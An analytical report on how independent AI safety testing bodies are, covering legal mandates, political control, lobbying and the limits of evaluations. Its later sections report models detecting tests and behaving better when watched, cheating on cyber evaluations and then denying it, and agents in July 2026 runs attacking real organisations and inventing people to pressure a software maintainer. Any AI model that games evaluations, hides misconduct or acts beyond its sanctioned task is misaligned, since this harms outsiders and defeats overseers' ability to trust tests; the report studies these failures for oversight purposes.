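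UK AISI had no more legal protection than the US centre, so it must have fared better for other reasons. Ministers in both main British parties wanted the institute, partly because it gave Britain influence over a technology that it mostly buys from abroad. The US body was the previous president's creation. British ministers also have no domestic company as powerful as OpenAI or Anthropic to promote or punish, so a frank report causes them fewer problems. None of this binds a future prime minister. UK AISI has survived one change of governing party, but both parties supported it, and it has not yet faced a government that regards it as an opponent's project.

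### Two readings of closer White House control

One argument for moving the centre's leaders closer to the president is that its tests counted for little in June, and testers who report to the people making the decision have a better chance of affecting it. The White House official who spoke to The Information said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre needed more resources, and a patron in the White House could help it get them. The arrangement can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters can hold a president responsible for AI policy but not a head of testing whom hardly anyone has heard of. Kratsios and Cairncross also both hold posts that require Senate confirmation.

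Critics object to secrecy as well as fearing muted findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, said in the Associated Press report that national security work needs discretion and secrecy, and that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Even if a classified test measures hacking skill well, the public cannot use it to learn whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

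The evidence so far favours the critics on secrecy. Accountability depends on outsiders knowing what officials did, and the White House has resisted telling them. In September it settled a lawsuit with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, over documents about its voluntary testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents around the end of October despite the agreement. An informal reporting line makes the problem worse, because each office can blame the other.

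There is much less evidence that anyone has altered a finding. No source in the Journal or Associated Press reports claims that an official changed a test result, and the centre continued to evaluate models internally after the halt. But the halt also removed the means of detecting such a change. The more hopeful reading rests mostly on predictions, some of which can be checked fairly soon. If the move brings prominence and money, the president's next budget request for the centre should exceed $10 million, and the centre should have a permanent head. If it brings accountability, the assessments should start to appear again, with dangerous details removed.

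Congress may provide some of that checking. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so from January their committee chairs can demand documents that members could only ask about in August. Changing the law will be harder, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The veto threshold also limits the prospects of a bill to put the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a committee in June.

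States can test models too. New York started its own programme in November, with more than 80 scientists and the computing power of a $500 million public-private partnership. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. They cannot replace a federal body that sees models before release, though they could make it harder for the federal government to keep quiet about faults in a widely used model.

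### When political control serves the industry

Political control and industry capture differ in who gives the instructions and whose interests they serve. Voters can reverse the priorities a government sets for a testing body in an election, but they never chose to let a developer set them. Political control can also hurt the industry. The June order took Anthropic's best models off the foreign market, and security officials who may delay a launch are worse for developers than the centre they already knew.

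This may be why OpenAI argued for strengthening the centre while the White House was restricting it. OpenAI praised the skill of the centre's testers and may simply have wanted competent testing. But a developer might also rather deal with a small civilian body that has no powers than with an intelligence agency, so OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the centre is independent, and neither does a developer's willingness to grant it access.

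Burns's removal shows how political control could be mistaken for protection against capture. A government worried about the revolving door might reasonably hesitate to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of testing Anthropic's models. Yet Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, remained the centre's head of AI safety. His post was less senior, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests officials objected to one company more than to industry ties in general.

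Political control serves the industry when companies persuade politicians to do what they could not ask testers to do. The June order may be an example. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked certain aspects. He had reportedly just taken calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed asks developers to let the government review some models for 30 days before release, but requires no licence or approval.

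By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence is suggestive at best. The policy moved towards what some companies wanted, and industry figures reportedly acted to bring that about. But Trump already opposed strict regulation, so he might have weakened the order without the calls. The industry also didn't agree on what it wanted. Sacks has attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competitors.

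The publication halt is different again, because it could help developers even if none of them asked for it. If the centre found a serious flaw in an American model this autumn, the developer would be spared a public report because security officials wanted secrecy. A cooling-off period for testers, a ban on gifts or a register of meetings with companies would not prevent this, since the testers might be honest and keen to publish.

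## Does a legal mandate make a body more independent?

No statute sets out the US centre's duties, so the White House could stop it from publishing without breaking any law. Reformers in Britain and the US therefore want to put their testing bodies on a statutory footing, which can mean at least three things.

A law can guarantee that a body exists. It can also give the body powers over companies, such as the right to demand a model or impose a fine, or protect it from politicians, for example by giving its head a fixed term that a minister can't cut short. A law can do one of these without the others. Ministers can't dissolve ARIA, a British research agency, until 2032, but it has no powers over companies, and ministers appoint its chair.

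| Body | Existence fixed in law | Powers over companies | Protection from politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Partly; the AI Act assigns it tasks | Yes, on the Commission's behalf | From national governments, not from commissioners |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | The law permits it but doesn't require it | No; the minister holds them | No |
| UK AISI | No | No | No |
| US centre today | No | No | No |
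| US centre under H.R. 9363 | Yes | No | None reported |
| US centre under the draft Great American AI Act | Yes | It would license auditors | None reported |

### A regulator inside the Commission

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of these bodies, but it is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency. The AI Act gives the Commission as a whole the power to fine developers. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French minister can't order the Office to spare a French company, but the commissioners themselves can overrule the Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, is also responsible for "technological sovereignty", which includes helping European technology companies grow.

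The Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate a model, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and evaluate it before release. If so, the Office has a legal power to evaluate models before release, which UK AISI can do only with the developer's consent.

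The Office used its powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned safety and security. Others concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, although the Office titled them "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For some other AI systems, a simple request carries no duty to reply. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 of the Act allows a fine for failing to comply, so these requests do bind in practice.

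The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. It did so after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In the same position, UK AISI could only have asked the companies again. But legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the European market, while these agents escaped during the companies' own tests. A legal power settles an argument about access only if the law clearly covers the case, and developers can afford to contest whether it does for years.

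They will be arguing with a small office. The Commission put the Office's total staff at more than 125 in 2025, and many of them don't work on frontier models. Outside scientists provide some of the missing expertise. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and national authorities, with Alessandro Abate of Oxford as lead scientific adviser. Under the Act, the panel can formally alert the Office if it thinks a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Office doesn't have to act on an alert, but receiving one would make it harder to claim later that it hadn't been warned.

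So far the Office has been gentle. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue". A gentle approach may be sensible in the first months of a complicated law. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that publicly urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

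### Did power attract pressure?

Stigler's theory predicts that companies will try hardest to influence the officials whose decisions can cost them the most. The record of the AI Act fits that prediction but doesn't prove it.

Much of the pressure came before the Office could fine anyone. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act for developers of general-purpose models. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, found in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while most other participants had much less chance to speak. Separate workshops are defensible, since developers know things about their models that nobody else does. But in March 2025, members of the European Parliament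 who had negotiated the Act protested that the latest draft of the Code made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

The US government also lobbied against the code that spring. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the Act for two years. The Commission published the code a week later anyway. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Meta did not.

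Companies had more success with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. This was close to what the companies had requested. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, which gave the Commission a practical reason for the delay as well. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the delay is at most a suspected case of capture.

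Industry didn't get everything it wanted. The Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and the Omnibus extended its responsibilities to AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Politicians in Brussels had more reason to listen to the thousands of European businesses that benefited from the delay than to the handful of American companies that the rules for frontier models mainly affect.

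Corporate Europe Observatory estimates that the digital industry's annual EU lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The figure covers lobbying on all digital laws, so it can't show how much of the increase the AI Act caused. There is no comparable figure for Britain. A developer that dislikes UK AISI's work can also withhold a model from it, which costs less than a lobbying campaign and leaves fewer records.

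Power also attracted pressure from Washington. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The Office's position inside the Commission matters most here, because the commissioners who would decide on a fine for OpenAI also negotiate trade with the US. They might reasonably decide that a €900 million fine wasn't worth a tariff on European cars, but an outsider couldn't tell that decision from leniency towards the company. An independent agency wouldn't have to consider tariffs, although it might also have less political support when threatened.

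### South Korea's permission

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research organisation. The following month, parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which wrote the institute into law. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

As passed, the Act allows the science minister to operate a safety institute and the government to fund it, but it does not oblige a future minister to keep the institute open or pay for it. The Act does give the institute a recognised purpose by listing its tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. A minister who wanted to turn it into a promotional agency would have to explain how that fitted those tasks.

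The minister also enforces the Act's safety duties on developers of very large models, and can investigate violations and order corrections. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would be negligible for a large developer, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The institute's testers work for the same ministry that promotes the country's AI industry. South Korea has put a safety body into law without making it independent or giving it power over companies.

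### Britain's postponed law

British ministers promised the institute powers and independence but delivered neither. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate within a year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding. He also said it would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day.

Ministers have since avoided the subject more often than refused outright. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Her reply avoided the question, because the institute does its main work before anyone uses a model.

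In February 2026, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan about putting the institute on a statutory footing. He said that its access to models before release was unparalleled and that he had seen "no reason" to reform its design, though he would keep it under review, according to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In May, Anneliese Dodds, an MP from his own party, asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, pointing out that the institute's testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan mentioned "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to Westminster Brief.

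Narayan's argument in February was reasonable at the time. A law might have led companies to do only what it required, when they were already giving the institute more, such as models with their safeguards switched off. Seven months later, Anthropic left the institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1, and the White House asked two developers to hold back their newest models. A British law could not have overridden an American order, but it would have given the developers a legal duty to set against an informal American request.

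Pressure for a law has since grown. In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of a power to stop dangerous development or use. Narayan had promised in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", IT Pro reported. But on 30 November Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street. The bill he promised to pass concerns the cyber security of essential services and would not oblige developers to submit models for testing.

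A future bill could also give UK AISI powers while leaving it under close ministerial control. The institute is moving to the Cabinet Office, nearer to the prime minister, although Kyle had planned to move it further away. A minister has more to gain from directing an institute that can demand any model than from directing a research team.

### Two American bills

Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would put the US centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. That authorisation would limit the centre's funding but not provide it, because Congress decides actual spending in separate yearly bills. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte proposed an amendment raising the figure to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop. Transformer reported another reason for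 the withdrawal, a House rule that capped such increases at $20 million at the time.

The bill would also commission a study on whether to move the centre out of NIST and whether it needs more authority. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further. It would authorise $100 million, separate the centre from NIST within the Commerce Department, and have it license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. As of July, the sponsors had not introduced the draft, and Transformer reported that a clause overriding state AI laws had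 left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then, including H.R. 9363, has to start again.

Transformer argues that establishing the centre in law would help protect it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The second claim is more convincing. Since January 2025 the administration has changed the centre's tasks, removed its director and stopped its publications, but it has never tried to abolish it. A law that only guaranteed the centre's existence would have prevented none of this. It might still help with recruitment, since specialists would know that the centre would probably outlast the president.

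### Who can dismiss the head?

American lawmakers used to protect regulators by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes several protections for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president may remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on the government securities it holds.

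On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court made most protection against removal unconstitutional. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it voted 6–3 to uphold the firing of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. The law allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump had said only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who exercise the president's power must be removable so that they "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. The Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her post while her case continues, according to the same report.

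An agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may still fall outside the rule, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). A body that only tested models and published research might try to claim this exception, though a unit of the Commerce Department that advises the president on national security would have a weak case. A body that licensed auditors would have almost no case, because granting licences is ordinary executive work. The more power Congress gives the US centre over companies, therefore, the less able it is to protect the centre's head from the president.

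Staggered terms also protect independence much less if the president can end them all on the same day. Congress can still put the centre's tasks and reporting duties into law. Britain has no equivalent constitutional barrier, so Parliament could give UK AISI's director a protected term, although a later Parliament could repeal it.

### Laws on paper and in practice

Economists have studied the gap between legal and actual independence most closely in central banks, where governments face a similar temptation. A government nearing an election may want low interest rates now and leave the resulting inflation to its successor. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks in 72 countries over the period 1950 to 1989. They scored each bank's law from 0 to 1 on 16 points, including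 how the governor was appointed and dismissed, who set monetary policy, and how far the bank had to lend to the government.

They also counted how often each bank changed its governor, as a sign of its independence in practice. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year, so a governor stayed about 13 months on average. Its law gave governors a four-year term, but by custom they offered to resign when the government changed, and sometimes when only the finance minister did.

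In industrial countries, inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank more independence. In developing countries, legal independence had no clear relation to inflation, but frequent changes of governor were associated with high inflation. The obvious explanation is that a law protects an official only where politicians generally obey it. Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, though, because a governor who always obeys the finance minister may stay for decades, and high inflation can itself get a governor fired.

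Studies of other regulators reach different but compatible conclusions about how much the law matters. Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) examined 16 regulators in Western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) used a larger sample and found that legal protection made regulators more independent, as did a stronger rule of law. Legal protection can help on average and still fail in a particular agency, and some agencies without it stay independent through reputation or custom.

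Cukierman and colleagues suggested that a central bank probably lacks independence if its governors change more often than about once every four or five years, because they then serve shorter terms than politicians. The British and American testing bodies have both changed heads far more often than that. UK AISI's director changed twice in under three years, a rate of about 0.7 a year, and the US centre had three heads between April and July 2026. But UK AISI's first two directors left for other government jobs, whereas the White House forced Burns out. The turnover rate doesn't distinguish between these departures, so anyone using it to judge a safety body also needs to know why each head left.

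## Can official tests keep up with the technology?

A safety body could lose its authority because its tests are out of date, even if it has a legal mandate, a director whom ministers can't dismiss and the right to demand any model. This can happen without anyone interfering with it. If ministers stop learning anything new from its results, they will turn to whoever has more recent ones, usually the developers.

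### When models reach the top of the scale

A test saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish between them or measure how much more they could do. UK AISI's tests of hacking skill have been saturating since spring 2026.

The institute estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert guesses for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to work out the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts that length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from autumn 2025.

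In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, did much better than either trend predicted. The institute said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so any steady trend implies a date when models will outgrow the tasks:

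months until saturation = doubling time × log₂(longest task ÷ current length)

Getting from 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about 5.5 doublings, or 44 months at the November rate and 26 at the February rate. Mythos Preview reached the limit within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, completing all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, so the comparison probably exaggerates the pace.

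Writing longer tasks helps only for a short time. Tasks of 48 hours would add two doublings, or just over nine months at the February rate, and the institute would have to pay experts for more than a working week to time each one properly.

The institute has kept its scale usable partly by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a length.

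The institute has also built harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step range. The institute then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on tougher ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The pass rate therefore distinguishes Sol from its successors, but it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a better hacker than GPT-6 Astra.

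Testers outside government have the same problem. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a software task AI models can complete. In January 2026 it increased its number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On 8 May it added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The results also depend on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable alternatives could lower recent models' time horizons at a 50 per cent success rate by up to 35 per cent, or double those at an 80 per cent success rate.

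Independent researchers had similar trouble in September with a set of 37 benchmarks for tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* had to add ten made-up benchmarks with longer tasks to get even a rough estimate of the model's ability.

UK AISI and METR both said publicly that their tests had reached a limit. In July, Constantin (2026) noted in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models were becoming too capable for existing benchmarks as the 1 August deadline for new US testing standards approached. The new American tests are classified, so if they reach a limit too, outsiders may not find out.

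### Does revising an estimate cost credibility?

UK AISI acknowledged that it had only six long tasks, few human timings for them and few models from which to draw a trend. It also checked whether one unusual model had produced the February estimate, but the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model it left out. METR's separate data on software tasks implied 4.2 months. The press treated the revision as news about AI rather than a mistake by the institute, as in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

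The delay in publishing the new figure is harder to defend. In December 2025, DSIT quoted Jade Leung calling the institute's trends report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on the speed of AI progress. Two months later the institute had nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time for hacking, but it described the new estimate as internal and explained it in a post in May. It may well have told ministers sooner, but anyone outside government who relied on the November figure that spring was using a number the institute had replaced.

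Both revisions were also towards faster progress. An unbiased forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to point to faster progress as slower, so two in a row towards faster progress would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Five in a row would happen about 3 per cent of the time, and readers would then be right to correct the official figure themselves. Faster progress makes the institute's work look more urgent, so announcing it is weaker evidence of candour than announcing a slowdown would be.

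Openly revising its forecasts has probably helped the institute more than it has hurt it. The revisions have reduced some people's confidence in the forecasts, but keeping the 8-month figure after Mythos would have reduced confidence in the institute's honesty as well. The institute could limit this loss of confidence by publishing a range from the start and replacing it as soon as its own staff stop believing it.

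### Tests that models can spot or cheat

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with the crash tests that American officials run on cars. Unlike a car, an AI model might behave better because it is being watched. Rost, citing earlier research, reports that frontier models can recognise safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjust their behaviour.

Suppose a model would take a harmful shortcut in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see the shortcut in only 2 per cent of runs, and would need 149 runs instead of 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognised every version of the test, they would never see it. A model that mistakes real life for an exercise could cause the opposite error, by doing things in a test that it would not do if it understood the consequences.

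Models can also distort test results by cheating. UK AISI put five leading models through 475 runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online or probed the testing software. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones. When the testers asked, the models admitted cheating less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

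A tester who checked only the final answer would count these runs as successes and overrate the models, as in Sayash Kapoor's flight-booking example. Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

Reading every step an agent takes is slow. At 20 minutes each, the 2,375 runs in the cheating study would take one person about 21 working weeks. The institute uses an AI monitor alongside manual review.

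### Less time and bigger bills

METR's account of its own work suggests how long a careful test takes. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which in theory should take a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious runs. This covers only one measure of ability, and a safety body may also have to test for biological weapons, manipulation and weak safeguards.

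Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models between them in September 2026. At METR's pace, one team would need five to ten weeks to test them one after another. Testing each named model once isn't always enough, because developers also change models between releases. When UK AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, it completed a second cyber range, which no model had done before. METR says it skips some releases. In May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models it had not yet measured.

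Harder tests also cost more to run. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes a UK AISI study that compared how long tasks take a human with how many tokens a model uses on them. A one-hour task took millions of tokens and a one-week task took billions. No model could finish the 32-step range, about 20 hours of human work, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A body that sets a low token limit to save money may therefore record a failure when the model has only run out of tokens.

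At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt at a week-long task using one billion tokens would cost $5,000. Thirty such tasks, with six attempts at each, would cost $900,000 per model. Testing ten models a year would use $9 million of the US centre's $10 million appropriation.

### The runs of July 2026

UK AISI's most serious known accident happened while it was comparing two cyber ranges, using 122 runs across seven models. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

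On these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35, but these rates are a poor guide to how either model behaves in ordinary use. Some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent. The developers' filters were also off, and the institute doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

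The institute had given the agents access to the internet, so they didn't break out of a closed system. In some runs, mistaken instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but by then it had been going on for up to three days.

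The institute had been warned by an earlier incident, in which a model in the cheating study used an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. The institute strengthened those systems and had described the incident by 22 July, but the runs that began three days later still had open internet access and no live monitoring. It seems to have been slower to see the danger to other people than the danger to itself.

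It disclosed the July runs on 4 August, a week after discovering them. It also notified GitHub, the code-hosting site involved, and said it planned an independent review by METR. Disclosing the attempted attack was probably the only sensible choice, since strangers had seen it happen on a public website. The admissions about mistaken instructions and missing monitoring are better evidence of honesty, because outsiders were much less likely to discover those faults.

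Writers emphasised different parts of the story. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* presented the runs as a discovery that showed the institute's worth. Both descriptions are fair, and they will be hard to separate in future accidents too, because testers learn most about a dangerous model when they give it the freedom to misbehave.

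Testers also work with models in a more dangerous state than the public sees, so they need a good safety record before they can credibly criticise a developer's. After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could now resume most of its work. The accident had restricted its most sensitive work for about two months, while many new models were being released.

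### Can evaluators fall too far behind?

Rost argues that the gap between testers and models could eventually defeat even a well-designed institution. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them. Testing an AI system's abilities is different, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous skill but can't prove that it lacks one. If the model also adapts to being tested, even full access to its internal workings may not be enough.

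Rost's evidence is a comparison of six oversight arrangements, which he rated alone. He acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions, because governments oversee the most capable models mainly by voluntary means. In May, UK AISI also published a report on how oversight might deteriorate as models improve, according to its blog.

The gap matters less if testers can check a result that they couldn't have produced. In Zero Energy, the models found ways in that the builders hadn't planned, but the builders could see that they had got in. Testers have no such check for a long piece of safety research with a subtle error. The institute warned in the study of cheating that undetected cheating is especially dangerous in this kind of work.

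The main practical reply to Rost is that testers can share tools and use AI themselves. METR has moved its testing to Inspect, the institute's free software, and in June the institute released more of the code behind its evaluations. The institute has also agreed to share research with its Australian counterpart. Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that it published technical guidance on those gaps in October. Sharing could save a lot of work. If ten bodies each wrote 20 long tasks and shared them privately, each would have 200. Rost adds that public tools can outlast the institution that made them.

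The tasks themselves are harder to publish, because developers could train models on them. METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private, so outsiders have to trust that those tasks are fair.

AI monitors would help most with reading. If a monitor flagged a tenth of the runs in the cheating study, one person could read the flagged runs in about two weeks, instead of taking 21 weeks to read them all. This works only if the monitor misses very little, and a monitor much weaker than the model it is monitoring may miss the cleverest cheating.

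The strongest monitors are likely to be frontier models, which come from the companies under test. A developer that withdrew from testing could take away a monitor as well as the model to be tested. A monitor from the same developer might also share the tested model's blind spots. Long tests add another dependence, because somebody has to pay for the tokens. METR acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access and tokens.

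Developers have also begun to set safety rules for testers. On 31 August Anthropic said that outside organisations testing its models with reduced cyber safeguards must isolate their systems, keep them off the internet by default and monitor the models throughout, according to Dey in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. These rules seem reasonable after the July runs. But Anthropic also has new software that can stop a test when a model tries to escape. If the company used it in official tests, it could end a run before the testers learned what the model would do next.

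A safety body can avoid some of this dependence by using an openly downloadable model as its monitor and running it on its own computers. This model will probably be weaker than the best commercial ones, but no developer or foreign government can switch it off. The body could measure how much weaker it is by using both kinds of monitor to check the same runs while it still has access to both.

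## Does the public trust these bodies?

Members of the public can't check whether a cyber range is hard enough or whether a monitor has missed a cheating model. If they want to rely on official tests, they have to judge the testers instead, and most have very little information about them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished between whom people trust and who deserves trust. Polls can measure the first fairly easily. The second is much harder to determine, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, so O'Neill thought that any form of audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having.

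To judge whether to trust someone, people need evidence that the person is honest, reliable and competent in the matter at hand, and a general attitude toward a group is not enough. Someone may distrust bank managers in general but trust one whose record she knows. Similarly, a Briton who distrusts ministers could reasonably believe UK AISI's report on a particular model.

O'Neill also pointed out that institutions had spent twenty or thirty years adding audits and targets to improve trust, while polls generally showed it falling. She thought this was partly because the new information meant little to non-experts. UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks has the same problem, because few readers can tell whether its findings are a reason to stop using the product.

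### Four parts of a reputation

*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as the set of beliefs that several audiences hold about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. Carpenter divides an agency's reputation into performance, morality, procedure and technical skill. The table applies these four parts to UK AISI.

| Part | What an outsider would ask | Evidence on UK AISI |
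|---|---|---|
| Performance | Do its tests make released models safer? | Developers try to fix the weaknesses it reports, but nobody has measured how much risk this removes |
| Morality | Does it put the public before companies and ministers? | It published an unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI's cooperation was in doubt |
| Procedure | Does it follow sound rules, even when they are inconvenient? | It disclosed the July accident within a week, but had run those tests without live monitoring |
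| Technical skill | Do its staff know what they are doing? | They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested |

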